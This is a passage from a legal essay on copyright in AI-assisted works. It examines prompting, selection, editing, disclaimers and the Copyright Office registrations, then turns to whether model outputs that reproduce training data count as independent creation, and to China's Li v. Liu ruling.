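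It also leaves out his choice among the variations and his work in Photoshop. But it is too high if he never seriously considered the first few hundred sets of pictures and chose only from the last set of four, because that choice supplies only two bits.

Bits also don't measure creativity. Someone who drew lots would have selected one picture out of 2,496, just as Allen did, without exercising any taste. A haiku contains few bits and can be copyrighted. So the figure of 11.3 bits can't show that Allen's choice was too small to be creative, but it does show that most of what distinguishes this picture from every other possible picture must have come from something other than his choice.

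The law on selection gives Allen little more support. Under *Feist*, an editor who chooses and arranges forty poems may have a copyright in the anthology, because the choice is visible in the book as a whole, but gets no rights in the poems themselves. Allen chose a single picture, so there is no collection that shows his choice. A magazine editor who looks through 2,496 submitted photographs and prints the best one is not the author of that photograph, however good the editor's judgment.

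Allen could reply that the editor played no part in making the photographs, whereas the model generated every image he chose from in response to his prompts. That difference is real, but relying on it makes his claim depend on the prompts again, and the selection adds very little to them.

### Editing in plain English

If Allen liked the stage in his 300th attempt, he could not keep it and ask only for better singers in front of it. Newer editing models let users do this.

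The footnote in which the U.S. Copyright Office sets aside models from 2025 mainly limits the scope of the case. The judge is reviewing a decision from 2023, so the record could not include those models. The government doesn't concede that a person who uses one of them becomes an author, but even if it won completely against Allen, it would have to argue that question again.

A typical editing system converts the existing picture into numbers and feeds them to the network along with the instruction, so the new picture depends on both. Some systems change only an area that the user has marked. Others regenerate the whole picture and may alter things the user wanted to keep.

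Being able to change one part of an image and keep the rest affects the argument in three ways. First, the comparison with dice becomes much weaker, because a player who may keep the sixes and roll only the rest will soon have all sixes. Second, the instructions can be more specific, because they refer to shapes that already exist and stay in place. In one of Allen's prompts, "Turn the singer on the left toward the window" would have expressed only a hope, but as an edit it refers to a particular figure. Third, a saved series of versions is evidence, because a court could compare the picture before and after each instruction to see what the instruction did.

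The Office has already moved somewhat in this direction. Its 2025 report discusses a Midjourney tool that lets a user outline part of a picture and regenerate it from a new prompt. In the example, a trail through a meadow becomes a stream. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website about AI and copyright, quotes the Office's view that such tools, "[u]nlike prompts alone", can let a user control where individual elements go. Whether the changes are original enough depends on the case. The Office has since registered a picture that a user built up region by region.

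The site's author welcomed this but objected that it makes no sense to separate this kind of editing from iterative prompting. The objection is partly right. The user who outlines the trail and types "meadow stream" still leaves the ripples and the banks to the model, just as Allen left the dresses. But the user's outline settles where the stream will go. If that is what counts, it is hard to see why it should matter whether the user draws the boundary with a mouse or writes "put a stream where the trail is", as long as the system does as asked. The Office would then be distinguishing instructions that fix where something goes from instructions that don't, and plain-English edits could be of either kind.

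Perkins Coie's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* raises a related complaint. The Office says that someone who hires an artist can oversee and direct the work, but according to the law firm, it never clearly explains why a person using AI can't do the same if they can show enough influence over the result. The rabbits are a reasonable answer for the Midjourney of 2022, but a weak one for a model that moves the left-hand singer when asked and leaves the others alone.

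Being able to correct an output one part at a time answers the objection that prompting is a lottery, but not the objection that the user is a client. Human artists have always been able to revise a picture on request and keep the parts the client liked, and programmers can do the same with a program. The woman from Payday could presumably have asked the team to change one feature and keep the rest, and the court's rule about customers would have been the same.

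To answer that, the user would have to show that the corrections supplied expression. Suppose a picture began as one of Allen's four images and then went through forty edits. If the user asked only for things like "more dramatic" and "nicer faces", they acted as a demanding client, however many times they asked. If the user specified where each singer stands, which way she faces, the color of each dress and where the light falls, they may be the author of that arrangement, much as Sarony was of the arrangement in his studio, but not of anything the edits left open.

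Users could revise a poem line by line with a chatbot well before image models allowed anything similar, because a chatbot normally receives the whole conversation so far, including its own drafts, each time it replies. The instruction and the result are also both text, so a user's words can go directly into the poem. A user who writes "end the third line with 'cold glass'" has supplied two of the poem's words, which is probably too little for a copyright. A user who gives instructions like this for an hour may have dictated most of the poem, while one who makes just as many requests for it to be sadder may not have written any of its lines.

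## Human contributions beyond the prompt

A person can hold copyright in part of an AI-assisted work even if their prompts don't make them the author of the AI's output. The U.S. Copyright Office registers what people draw, write, edit or arrange themselves, as long as they exclude the AI-generated material from the claim. By June 2023, it had received fewer than 100 applications that it knew involved generative AI. By January 2025, it had registered hundreds of such works, and a year later it told the court in Allen's case that it had registered thousands.

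Drawings, edits and arrangements count as independently created because in each case the person gave part of the finished work its form. The usual difficulty is saying where that part ends.

### Zarya of the Dawn

The US Copyright Office registered Kristina Kashtanova's 18-page comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, on 15 September 2022, according to Cooley's *US Copyright Office Grants Limited Registration for AI-Generated Graphic Novel* (2023). The application didn't mention that Midjourney had produced the pictures. The Office found out after Kashtanova announced the registration on social media, and in February 2023 it decided to cancel the certificate and issue a narrower one.

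The new registration covers the text and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of that text and the AI-generated artwork, as quoted in Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"*. Kashtanova wrote the words, chose the pictures and matched them with the text in the panels. Readers can see this arrangement on the page, as they can in an anthology of other people's poems.

The registration doesn't cover the pictures themselves, although Kashtanova described writing "hundreds or thousands" of prompts for them. In the Office's view, a stranger may print an unedited picture of Zarya on a T-shirt but may not reprint a page of the comic. Kashtanova had also edited some of the pictures, and the Office said these edits "could provide human authorship" and that the new certificate would not exclude them. Some pictures may therefore be partly protected, but the certificate's wording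 doesn't show which.

### Rose Enigma and the drawing that survived

Kashtanova's next application was for a single picture, *Rose Enigma*. This time Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand and gave the drawing to the image generator Stable Diffusion, with a prompt asking for a photorealistic young cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. The Office calls a person's own work an expressive input when it is used this way.

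When a person supplies a drawing, a typical system adds some noise to it and then removes the noise in the usual way, instead of starting from pure noise as it does with a prompt alone. With a moderate amount of noise, the main outlines survive and the model supplies new surfaces and details, but with a lot of noise, little of the drawing is left. According to the Copyright Alliance, the Office accepted the argument that someone who starts from their own work can foresee a "limited range of specific expressive output".

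The Office found that several features of the drawing were still clearly perceptible in *Rose Enigma*, including the outline of the mask, the position of the nose, mouth and cheekbones, the arrangement of the stems and rosebuds, and the shape and placement of four leaves. Kashtanova disclaimed the realistic, three-dimensional look of the nose, lips and rosebuds, and the lighting and shadows in the background. The Office compared the result to a derivative work, such as a translation or film adaptation, in which a later author's copyright covers only what that author added. In *Rose Enigma* the machine made the later additions, so the copyright covers only the human's earlier contribution.

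Ankit Sahni was less successful with *SURYAST*. He gave an AI painting app called RAGHAV one of his own photographs and van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as a model for the style. Ladhani (2026) explains in *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* that the Office refused registration because the app had determined where many of the expressive elements went, and Sahni's contribution could no longer be "distinguished or separated" from the app's. He could still have a copyright in the photograph, but the Office saw nothing of it in the new picture that it could register.

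The comparison makes sense for visibility, but the requirement that the human part be separable is harder on applicants. Two people can be joint authors of a work even if nobody can tell their contributions apart, because both are authors and they share the whole. If one contributor is a machine, the Office has to exclude the machine's part, which it can't do without identifying that part. A person whose contribution runs through the entire picture may therefore get less protection than someone who contributed four leaves.

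A translation raises the same problem in text. In a webinar published as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), staff considered a woman who writes her memoir in Japanese and has AI translate it into English. They said she should register the Japanese text, because the English version "does not contain any human authorship." But they also said that anyone who unlawfully copied the AI translation of a similar book in Spanish would infringe the original. That can be true only if some of the author's expression, such as the order of scenes and the way she develops them, survives in the translation. The statement that the English version contains no human authorship therefore looks too strong, especially after the Office's 2025 report on perceptible inputs.

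### A Single Piece of American Cheese

Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI image company Invoke, started with a prompt and used no drawing of his own. The prompt asked for fractured glass, faces in the facets, glazed brushstrokes and "spaghetti noodle hair". According to Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025), the model generated three images, and Keirsey put one on a digital canvas and enlarged it.

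He then used inpainting, which regenerates one marked region of a picture at a time. Invoke reports doing this more than 35 times in ten minutes. The additions included a third eye, an upper body, internal organs and the melting slice of cheese that gave the picture its title, *A Single Piece of American Cheese*.

The Office refused registration in August 2024 for lack of human authorship. Invoke replied with more evidence, including a time-lapse video, and the Office registered the picture on 30 January 2025, the day after it published its report on prompts. Invoke is the legal author as Keirsey's employer.

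Invoke claimed copyright only in the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the regenerated pieces, not in the pieces themselves. Keirsey had decided to put an eye in one place and cheese in another, and had chosen among the versions the model offered for each. Others may therefore copy the cheese on its own, but not the whole composition.

Effort doesn't count under *Feist*, so Allen's estimated 114 hours of work gave him no advantage over Invoke's ten minutes. Invoke also claimed much less than Allen, which helps explain why it got a registration and he did not. If Allen had claimed only an arrangement and could have shown how he made it, the Office would find the different outcomes harder to justify.

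The registration is still a weak precedent. Invoke sells the software and wanted to find the "floor" for protection, so it chose a case close to the limit and documented it unusually well. Its program saved every accepted region as a separate layer. The Patry Copyright Blog found the changes slight and credited this record of creative choices with changing the Office's mind. A court could still decide that the arrangement isn't creative enough. *American Cheese* is also the most recent of the six decisions that Ladhani surveyed in July 2026, so the newer editing models have yet to produce a comparably well-known example.

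### How the disclaimer works

An applicant whose work contains an appreciable amount of AI-generated material has to exclude that material from the copyright claim. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) tells applicants to describe the human contribution in the "Author Created" field and the AI-generated material in the "Material Excluded" field. Applicants repeat what they are claiming in the "New Material Included" field. They still submit a complete copy of the work, including the excluded parts.

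The test for "appreciable" is whether the material would be original enough for copyright if a human had made it. In the webinar, U.S. Copyright Office staff showed a picture of a car and a deer in a forest. If a person had drawn the car and the deer and AI had generated the forest, the applicant would have to disclaim the forest. If a person had drawn everything and used AI to sharpen the image, or to change the background from green to blue, the applicant would have nothing to disclaim. A novelist who wrote her book herself also doesn't have to mention plot ideas that came from a chatbot. But a children's author who got stuck six or seven times and used two rhyming lines from a model each time should exclude those lines.

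The rule is older than generative AI. The Copyright Act lets the Copyright Office ask for information bearing on the "existence, ownership, or duration of the copyright", and application forms asked people to identify the new matter in a work as early as 1909. Someone who adds an introduction and illustrations to an old novel has to exclude the novel from the claim in the same way. The Office may cancel a registration if the applicant failed to disclose AI-generated material, and a court may disregard the registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information that would have led the Office to refuse it.

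A disclaimer may consist only of the words "some artwork generated by AI", so the government is being generous when it says in Allen's case that disclaimers give courts and the public a "meaningful, accurate record" of what an author contributed. One official in the webinar more modestly called the disclaimer a flag on the registration, which leaves courts to work out the details if there is a dispute. A flag helps someone decide whether to hire a lawyer, but it doesn't show a stranger which parts of the work are free to copy.

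### What Allen turned down

Allen's Photoshop edits are a different kind of contribution because he made them by hand to a finished output. The Office's guidance allows copyright in such changes if they are creative enough in themselves. The copyright covers only what the person added, as with the engraver's copyright in a mezzotint.

The examiner told Allen that the final picture showed "new creative authorship" and that the Office would consider registering it if he limited his claim to that authorship. Allen called the requirement to disclaim the rest "troubling" and went on claiming the entire image. The government's brief gives no more of his reasoning, but a disclaimer would have excluded almost everything that people admired about the picture, because its figures, poses, composition and lighting are nearly identical to those in the Midjourney image.

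He might not have got the registration. The U.S. Copyright Office says in one part of its brief that it would have issued a certificate, but elsewhere only that it was willing to consider one. In its final decision, the Office said that he could file a new application and explain why his changes were original enough. Painting in a new element might be enough, but removing blemishes probably wouldn't be. Ladhani notes that the Office had also described his and Midjourney's contributions as "inextricably merged, inseparable". That description is hard to reconcile with the offer to register his part.

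A limited registration might still have been useful to Allen. A seller who copies the finished image also copies Allen's edits, so Allen could have sued over those edits if they were more than trivial. He would have had no claim against someone who worked from the unedited Midjourney image, which used to be hard to find but now appears beside the finished work in the government's brief.

### A poster with four sources

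Suppose an illustrator makes an ink drawing of a lighthouse keeper in a heavy coat, holding up a lantern. She has a model color the drawing, and it adds detailed shading but leaves her lines in place. She dislikes the face, so she paints a new one over it by hand. She then generates images of a harbor, a desert and a forest and sets them side by side on a poster. The keeper strides across all three, with one boot in the harbor and the lantern among the trees.

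On the Office's approach, the rights would probably divide like this:

| Element | Who determined it | Protected? | What a stranger may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inked figure | The illustrator | Yes, wherever her lines are still visible | Draw a different keeper with a lantern |
| Color and shading | The model | No | Use the same colors and shading on another figure |
| The new face | The illustrator | Yes, if it is more than a trivial change | Paint another weathered face |
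| Each background | The model | No | Copy it, crop it and sell it |
| The composition | The illustrator | Yes, if it is creative enough | Combine the same backgrounds differently, with another figure |

A stranger who reproduces the whole poster infringes the illustrator's rights in the figure, the face and the composition. Copying only a piece of the forest, without any part of the keeper, infringes nothing. Anyone may also copy the coloring, but copying the colored keeper means copying the protected lines too.

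Her right to the composition is the least certain. The Office's 2025 report, as quoted by the consulting firm ML Strategies, says that protection "may also cover" the arrangement of human and AI-generated material. Three landscapes in a row might be too obvious an arrangement to qualify, but the keeper's stride across them makes it look like a creative choice.

If the model had redrawn the keeper in another pose while coloring him and kept none of her lines, she would be in much the same position as Sahni. If it had only filled the coat with flat blue, she might not need to mention the coloring. The simplest course would be to register the ink drawing before giving it to the model, as Office staff advised in the webinar. That application would need no disclaimer, and she could use the registration against anyone who copied the figure from the finished poster.

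### Choosing regions and choosing words

Like Allen, Keirsey typed prompts and kept the results he liked, but he worked on one part of the picture at a time. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration* (2025) repeats the objection to treating the two methods differently and proposes asking only whether a person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, "through whatever means."

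The Office bases its answer on the control that regional tools give users over placement. The software provides part of that control. If a user marks the forehead and asks for an eye, the rest of the picture stays the same, and any eye that appears will be on the forehead. A user who instead includes "a third eye on the forehead" in a long prompt might get two eyes, or four, and a different face each time.

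A viewer can see in the picture the positions Keirsey marked for the eye and the cheese, but not the words of a prompt. That is a good reason to treat marking a position differently from writing a prompt, at least until systems can reliably place things from a written description.

Even sympathetic readers have trouble drawing the line between a person's edits and the model's. Ladhani describes Keirsey as manually erasing and adjusting parts of the image, and thinks the copyright claim would probably have failed if Keirsey had told the model to make the changes. But Invoke itself says the model regenerated those regions. If so, the Copyright Office registered an image that may well fail Ladhani's test.

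Copyright can cover the arrangement of a picture's elements without covering the elements themselves. Someone who makes a collage from old engravings, for example, has rights in the arrangement but not in the engravings. A reader who commented on the ChatGPT Is Eating the World post found it absurd that the Office would protect the placement of the cheese on the head but not the cheese, when a painting or photograph of a slice would have qualified. The cheese is unprotected, like any other prompted output, because Keirsey decided where the slice would go but not how it would melt. If he had drawn the outline of every drip and had the model fill in the yellow, the shape of the cheese would have been his as well.

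## When the model copies: the non-copying half of the test

Even if a court decided that someone who wrote a very exact prompt had originated the resulting picture, that person would have no copyright in any part that came from somebody else's work. Nobody has accused Allen of copying, but developers train models on other people's pictures and text, and a model can sometimes reproduce them for a user who has never seen them.

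Under copyright law, a person must have created a work independently to own it, and a person accused of infringement can answer that they created theirs independently. In *There's No Such Thing as Independent Creation*, the law professor Buccafusco (2023) calls copying "the other side of the independent creation coin." The rules for proving copying come mostly from infringement suits, but they also help show what a prompter can own.

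### How an owner proves copying

A copyright owner who sues must show that the defendant did something only the owner may do, such as reproducing or distributing the work. The owner must also show that the two works are substantially similar in their protected expression, and that they are similar because the defendant copied. Sometimes the owner has direct evidence of copying, such as a confession or, in an example from *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, a video of the defendant using tracing paper. Usually the owner has to rely instead on evidence that the defendant had access to the work, meaning a chance to see or hear it, and on similarities that copying explains better than anything else does.

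Similarity often has explanations other than copying by the defendant. Two photographs of Grand Central Station at midday look alike because they show the same place. Two songs may borrow from the same older song or resemble each other by coincidence, and occasionally the plaintiff copied the defendant. The four invented subscribers in Feist's telephone book ruled out these explanations, since Feist could have got them only from Rural.

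A defendant who says "I made this myself" is offering one of these other explanations. If the court accepts it, the owner loses, even if the two works are identical.

### George Harrison and the Chiffons

A defendant can say this sincerely and still be wrong. The standard example is *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The owner of "He's So Fine", a hit for the Chiffons, sued over George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord". Both songs repeat a short phrase, *sol-mi-re*, four times and then repeat a second phrase, four times in the older song and three in Harrison's. Both also have the same grace note (a brief ornamental note) in the same place. Harrison's expert had never come across that sequence anywhere else.

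Harrison knew the Chiffons' song, which had been one of the top hits in England for seven weeks in 1963. Judge Owen questioned him at length and did not believe that he had copied it deliberately. Owen concluded that Harrison had tried out various combinations of notes and liked this one because "his subconscious knew it already had worked" in a song he did not consciously remember. Owen still held that this was infringement. He cited the page of *Sheldon* on which Learned Hand imagines a man composing Keats's ode anew. The two cases are consistent because Hand's man had never known the ode.

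Harrison may not have thought of all the notes himself. The singer Billy Preston recorded the song first, and Owen thought Preston might have supplied the second phrase and the grace note during the session. Harrison agreed with Owen that he had felt this was a successful way to sing the song and had kept it. Owen treated Harrison as the composer and said it would make no difference if Preston had composed part of the song. Harrison was therefore held liable for notes he may only have accepted, which is close to what a prompter does. But Preston must have known the Chiffons' song too, so the case doesn't show what happens when the person who accepts the notes has never heard the original.

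Buccafusco thinks courts can't answer the question Owen asked, because authors often don't know whether they are inventing a tune or remembering one, and nobody else can find out. He also complains that courts tend to believe people who claim originality and disbelieve people accused of copying. One of his proposals is to abandon the idea of subconscious copying. A more radical one is to ignore copying and ask only whether the new work is different enough from earlier ones.

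His first objection is weaker for generative models. Nobody could search Harrison's memory, but training data consists of files, and an expert with access to them can look for a particular song or picture. But many developers keep their training data secret, and near-copies are hard to find among billions of files. Even if the work is there, someone still has to decide whether the resemblance came from it.

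### Whose access counts?

Suppose a user asks an image model for a wolf in a snowy wood and gets a close copy of a painting by an artist the user has never heard of. The developer had trained the model on that painting.

A user who never saw the painting can argue that they can't have copied it. National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* (2026) sets out this defence and a second one, that the user lacked the "volition" courts have required for direct infringement. Volition means roughly that the defendant's own conduct caused the copy. The Copyright Office compares prompters to clients who give an artist general directions. If users control the output too little to be its authors, they may also play too small a part in making the copy to be liable for it.

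The artist can answer that the user had access through the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, a briefing for Congress updated on 17 November 2026, suggests that an owner might prove access by showing that the developer trained the model on the work. The National Law Review also quotes *Pye v. Mitchell* (1978), in which an appeals court said that a defendant may be liable for copying from "a third party, who in turn had copied from the plaintiff." A person who copies a poem from a plagiarist has copied the original poet, even without reading the original. The user's innocence doesn't help either, since infringement doesn't require fault.

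In March 2026, the National Law Review wrote that courts had not yet directly decided whether users are liable for infringing outputs. The Congressional Research Service's November briefing cites no ruling on whose access to the copied work counts. It mentions a pending lawsuit by Disney and Universal over copied characters, but that suit is against Midjourney, not its users. In *Who Is Liable for Infringing Generative AI Output?*, the law professor Pager proposes that a user should usually be directly liable only if the prompt was meant to draw on a specific protected work. Under his proposal, the company running the system would be liable if the model had learned from the work and produced something substantially similar.

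Pager's division may be a sensible way to decide who should pay, but the artist has the better argument about whether the user owns the wolf. Under *Feist*, copyright covers only what is original to the person claiming it. The wolf came from the artist's painting, whether or not the user is to blame for that, so the user has no better claim to it than Harrison had to the Chiffons' tune.

Prompters who claim authorship also have trouble denying that the model's copying is theirs. They usually say the model is a tool, like a camera, so whatever it produces is their own work. If so, they have also copied whatever it copies. They could instead compare the model to a hired painter, whose plagiarism is not the client's fault, but the client isn't the author of the rest of the painting either.

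But a person can be liable for a copy without being an author. Someone who photocopies a novel has written nothing but may well have infringed the copyright. The National Law Review itself quotes a 2008 decision in which volition comes from "the person who actually presses the button". A user could therefore have no copyright in the wolf and still be liable to the artist.

### What models reproduce

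*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* collects several examples of models reproducing works. The image model Stable Diffusion produced a copy of a photograph of Ann Graham Lotz that was grainier than the original and slightly shifted, but immediately recognizable. Kent Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to fill in missing character names in sentences from copyrighted books, and it gave the right names. General knowledge of English can't supply a character's name, so the model had learned something about those books. But it might have learned it from plot summaries, so the test doesn't prove that the books themselves were in the training data.

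To repeat a passage word for word, a language model has to draw the right token at every step. If the right token has a 99 percent chance each time, a 50-token passage comes out whole about 61 percent of the time (0.99^50). At 90 percent, that falls to about half of one percent (0.9^50), and at 20 percent to roughly one in 10^35. A model will therefore repeat a long passage only if training has made almost every next token nearly certain. This is most likely with text that appears many times in the training data, and researchers have found some items repeated more than 60,000 times in a single collection. The arithmetic also suggests that coincidence is a very poor explanation for a long exact match.

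Some prompts produce a famous character without naming one. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* describes asking Midjourney for "an adventurous archaeologist with a whip and a fedora". The result was a dark-haired man with stubble, a brown jacket, a white shirt and a pouch slung across his shoulder. He looks like Indiana Jones, although the prompt mentioned neither the name nor any of those features. Still, the prompt hints at the character, since few other archaeologists carry a whip. Another prompt in the paper, "ice princess", produced portraits that somewhat resemble Elsa from *Frozen*. But much of the resemblance comes from flowing hair, ice crystals and shades of blue, which are standard in such pictures and free for anyone to use.

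These examples show that copying happens, but not how often. Pager says that people at first dismissed it as improbable or blamed it on "adversarial" prompts, which are designed to extract protected material. He says recent studies have found that it happens with "nontrivial frequency", but he gives no rate.

Someone who types "Snoopy" knows about Snoopy, so the prompt is evidence of both access and intention. That user can't claim to have created the dog independently in either sense. The person who asked for an archaeologist may have had no film in mind, but still can't claim the jacket and the stubble, because they came from the model and not from the prompt. If the model took them from the films, they also belong to someone else.

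Most ordinary prompts probably don't raise this problem. Courts compare an output with one earlier work at a time. A picture that doesn't resemble any particular work in the training data doesn't infringe any of those works, even though producing it depended on all of them. A model's training on protected works therefore isn't enough to show that a given output is a copy.

### Section 103(a) and unlawful training

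Section 103(a) of the Copyright Act covers new works that use existing material, such as translations, sequels and anthologies. It denies copyright to any part of the new work "in which such material has been used unlawfully." If an anthology includes ten stories but the editor had permission for only nine, the editor has no copyright in the part that uses the tenth. An unauthorized translation of a whole novel normally has no protection at all, because the novel's expression runs throughout it. Fair use is lawful, so a parody that qualifies as fair use keeps its copyright.

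*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* applies this rule to outputs. If an output infringes an earlier work that it adapts, nobody gets a separate copyright in it, even if it also contains new authorship. A careful prompter who specified where forty things stand in a picture might have a claim to the arrangement. But if the figure in the middle turned out to be Indiana Jones, they would lose any claim to the figure and perhaps to much of the arrangement around it, since it is hard to say where one "part" of a picture ends.

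It matters whether this rule also covers works made with a model whose developer broke the law during training. In 2025, a federal judge in California held that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made fair use of books when it trained on them. But he held that downloading pirated copies to keep in a central library was not fair use, and in July 2026 the court approved a $1.5 billion settlement. If the rule covered every output of such a model, a person who wrote a poem with Claude's help might lose protection because of downloads they knew nothing about.

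Fenwick and Jurcys argue that this would be unfair. They think the company that provides the system should bear the burden and cost of determining whether its training was lawful, and that the answer should not affect whether a user's work is original. The wording of section 103(a) supports them on this point. It denies protection to parts of a work that use someone else's material unlawfully, and a poem that contains nothing from the pirated books has no such part.

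Their argument fails if the material appears in the output. If eight lines of the poem come from somebody's song, the user didn't write those lines, even if the model was lawfully trained. If using them was also unlawful, section 103(a) denies protection to that part of the poem, and the quoted rule makes no exception for people who didn't know.

### The same picture twice

Two strangers type "celadon owl pitcher" into the same image model, happen to get the same seed, and receive the same picture. Neither has seen the other's picture, so under the ordinary rule neither has copied the other, and if prompters are authors, both have a copyright. Judge Frank accepted this consequence in *Alfred Bell*, quoting a textbook that said there could be several valid copyrights in "closely identical or even identical works". Connolly, writing about authorship, imagines someone who independently writes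 the same book as the novelist Michael Crichton. Crichton could license the film rights to Universal, and the other author could license the same story to Sony.

The comparison with Crichton makes the two strangers' claim to authorship look stronger than it is. Two people who independently wrote the same novel would each have chosen every word, and the match would be an extraordinary coincidence. The owl pictures match because the same model computed both from the same three words and the same seed. This explains how they can match without either person copying the other, but it also suggests that the shape of the owl came from neither of them. Each would have a much stronger claim if they had independently written the same 400-word prompt, but that hardly ever happens. The more likely strangers are to get the same picture, the less each of them probably contributed to it.

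Copying is also harder to prove when a model can give two people identical outputs. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* notes that if two image files match bit for bit, one is almost certainly a copy of the other, because two people who scan or draw something separately never produce quite the same file. That inference is unreliable if both people could have generated the file from the same prompt and seed. A court would need other evidence, such as the services' logs, and the National Law Review advises users to keep records of their prompts.

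Suppose the first person posts her prompt, settings and seed online. A second person enters them and gets her picture without opening her image file. He can't claim independent creation, since he took everything he typed from her. But whether he has copied a picture that belongs to her depends on whether she was its author.

If her prompt had specified the picture in enough detail to make her its author, he has reproduced her expression, much as someone who plays a tune from a composer's score reproduces the tune without having heard it. If she had written only "celadon owl pitcher", the seed would let him find a particular owl, but noting down the seed wouldn't mean she had designed that owl. He and everyone else would then be free to use the picture. As with Guetta's verse, running the prompt again with other seeds would help to show how much of the picture her words had determined.

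### "AI could have made it"

In 2026 a defendant tried to use AI to excuse ordinary copying. Nick Vedros, a commercial photographer, had made a picture for a dog food campaign. It shows a dog with its front paws on a scale while a cat looks on. The dog's collar lies beside the scale, as if the dog had taken it off to weigh less. According to PetaPixel's *‘AI Could Have Made It,’ Blogger Claims After Photographer Sues* (2026), the picture first appeared in 2007 and Vedros registered it in 2014. In 2016 a Labrador breeding business put the whole photograph, without credit, at the top of a blog post about canine obesity. The post had 43 views by the time the business removed the picture.

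Reed Smith's *This is not the defense you're looking for* reports that the breeder argued fair use and did not deny infringement. One factor in fair use is harm to the market for the original. The breeder said there could be no such harm, because anyone could have generated a similar picture with AI, so the photograph had no real commercial value.

On 14 May 2026 Chief Judge Matthew Brann, of the federal trial court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, ruled for Vedros and left the remedy for later. He understood the breeder to argue that copyright does not protect works that AI could have generated, and wrote that such a holding "would destroy the foundations of copyright law." In a footnote he added that the breeder could also have photographed its own dogs, or perhaps sculpted Michelangelo's David, depending on its talent. On the breeder's logic, copyright would protect only works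 "which no machine or human could recreate."

The market argument is a little better than Brann's answer suggests, since a cheap substitute can lower the price of a photograph. But the argument would only have helped to show that Vedros lost little money. The breeder never claimed to have made the picture independently, so *Vedros* isn't strictly a ruling on independent creation, but its reasoning readily applies. Independent creation is a fact about how a particular work was made. Hand's imaginary poet owns his ode because he composed it, and a plagiarist who could have composed it would still be a plagiarist. Prompters can't rely on what they could have made either. Allen may be able to paint opera singers in helmets by hand, but that doesn't make him the author of the ones Midjourney generated.

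A technical proposal by Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak comes closer to making hypothetical independence useful. It measures whether a model trained on a work behaves almost exactly like one that wasn't. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* objects that copyright law doesn't work that way. Still, if a model never trained on the painting of the wolf would produce the same wolf just as often, the resemblance is weak evidence of copying. The measure could help a defendant argue that the match was a coincidence, but it couldn't excuse actual copying.

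In *Blogger's Photo Republication Isn't Fair Use*, the law professor Goldman tested what the breeder had said was possible. He gave ChatGPT a paraphrase of the court's description and got a usable picture of a dog on a scale with a cat nearby, although the numbers on the scale were upside down. He thinks bloggers can now easily get a lawful substitute this way, and he is probably right, since nobody owns the idea of a dog on a scale. But he also notes that Vedros's photograph may have been in ChatGPT's training data, so the picture doesn't show that the model could have produced one like it independently.

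## How other legal systems put the question

Courts outside the United States have decided several cases in which someone prompts a model, publishes the picture and sues another person for copying it. American courts have yet to decide such a case. *Feist* treats independent creation as a separate half of originality, but most of these foreign courts don't. Independent creation in the sense of origin is usually part of a broader phrase, such as the author's "own" creation, and in the sense of not copying, it comes up when a defendant denies having copied. China's wording is closest to the American test, yet a prompter has won there.

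### "Tenderness Sent by the Spring Breeze"

China's Copyright Law protects original "intellectual achievements" in literature, art and science. The Chinese word for originality, *duchuangxing*, combines "independent" with "creative", and judges look for both. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court said that an original work must be "independently created by the author" (the Chinese is literally closer to "completed independently") and show the author's personal expression.

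On 24 February 2023 Li used Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic portrait of a young woman at dusk. Two days later Li posted it on the social media platform Xiaohongshu under the title "Tenderness Sent by the Spring Breeze", with a tag saying that it was an AI illustration. On 2 March a blogger, Liu, used it to illustrate a poem, without Li's watermark. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan, and gave the court a video that repeated the process:

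1. Li downloaded a version of the model tuned for Asian faces, and an add-on for traditional Chinese dress. Other users had published both.
2. Li typed a prompt describing the type of picture, the woman's face and hair, the light and the look of the film. A long "negative prompt" listed things to avoid, and Li had copied nearly all of it from an online forum.
3. Li set 33 rounds of denoising, a prompt strength of 9 and the seed 2692150200, and generated the first picture.
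4. Li reduced the add-on's weight to 0.75 and generated a second.
5. Li changed the seed to 2692150199 and generated a third.
6. Li added more words to the prompt, including "elegent" (misspelled), "coolpose" and "masterpiece". The fourth picture was the one Liu used.

The court accepted that the model had "drawn" the lines and colors and that Li had not specified exactly how. But Li had designed the figure through the prompt, arranged the layout through the settings, and kept adjusting both after seeing the first result. The court regarded these as aesthetic choices. It also found that the picture was not a "mechanical" achievement, one that comes out the same whoever follows the formula, because Li got different pictures during the trial by changing single words and settings. Since nobody offered evidence to the contrary, it concluded that Li had completed the picture independently.

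The judges also considered the comparison with commissioning a painter, on which the US Copyright Office relies. They agreed that the painter is normally the creator, but said this is because a painter has a will and makes his own choices. They reasoned that a model has no will, so it cannot be the creator, and "it is still human beings using tools to create." They also ruled out the model's designers as creators, because the designers had put their effort into making the tool and their license claimed no rights in its output.

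This resembles the argument that Guetta must be the author of his verse because nobody else is. The Beijing judges relied on it but also required Li's own intellectual input. Their evidence shows that Li influenced the picture, not that Li determined its expression. One of the three revisions only lowered the seed by one, and Li could not have known what that would change. The demonstration at trial has a similar weakness, because a picture that changes when a word changes may still depend on the model for nearly everything a viewer sees.

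Li chose some of the picture's visible features, such as the braids, the evening light and the woman's gaze toward the camera. The Copyright Office would probably treat most of these choices as ideas, whereas the Beijing court treated them as part of Li's personal expression. The two approaches differ more over how specific a choice must be to count as expression than over what Li did.

They also differ over policy. The court wrote that copyright exists mainly to encourage creation, and that protecting pictures like Li's would lead more people to create with the newest tools. The South China Morning Post's *Why Chinese court's landmark decision recognising copyright AI-generated image benefits creators* reports that Zhu Ge, one of the judges, later said the same in public. That may be a good reason for copyright in prompted pictures, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular person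 is the author of one.

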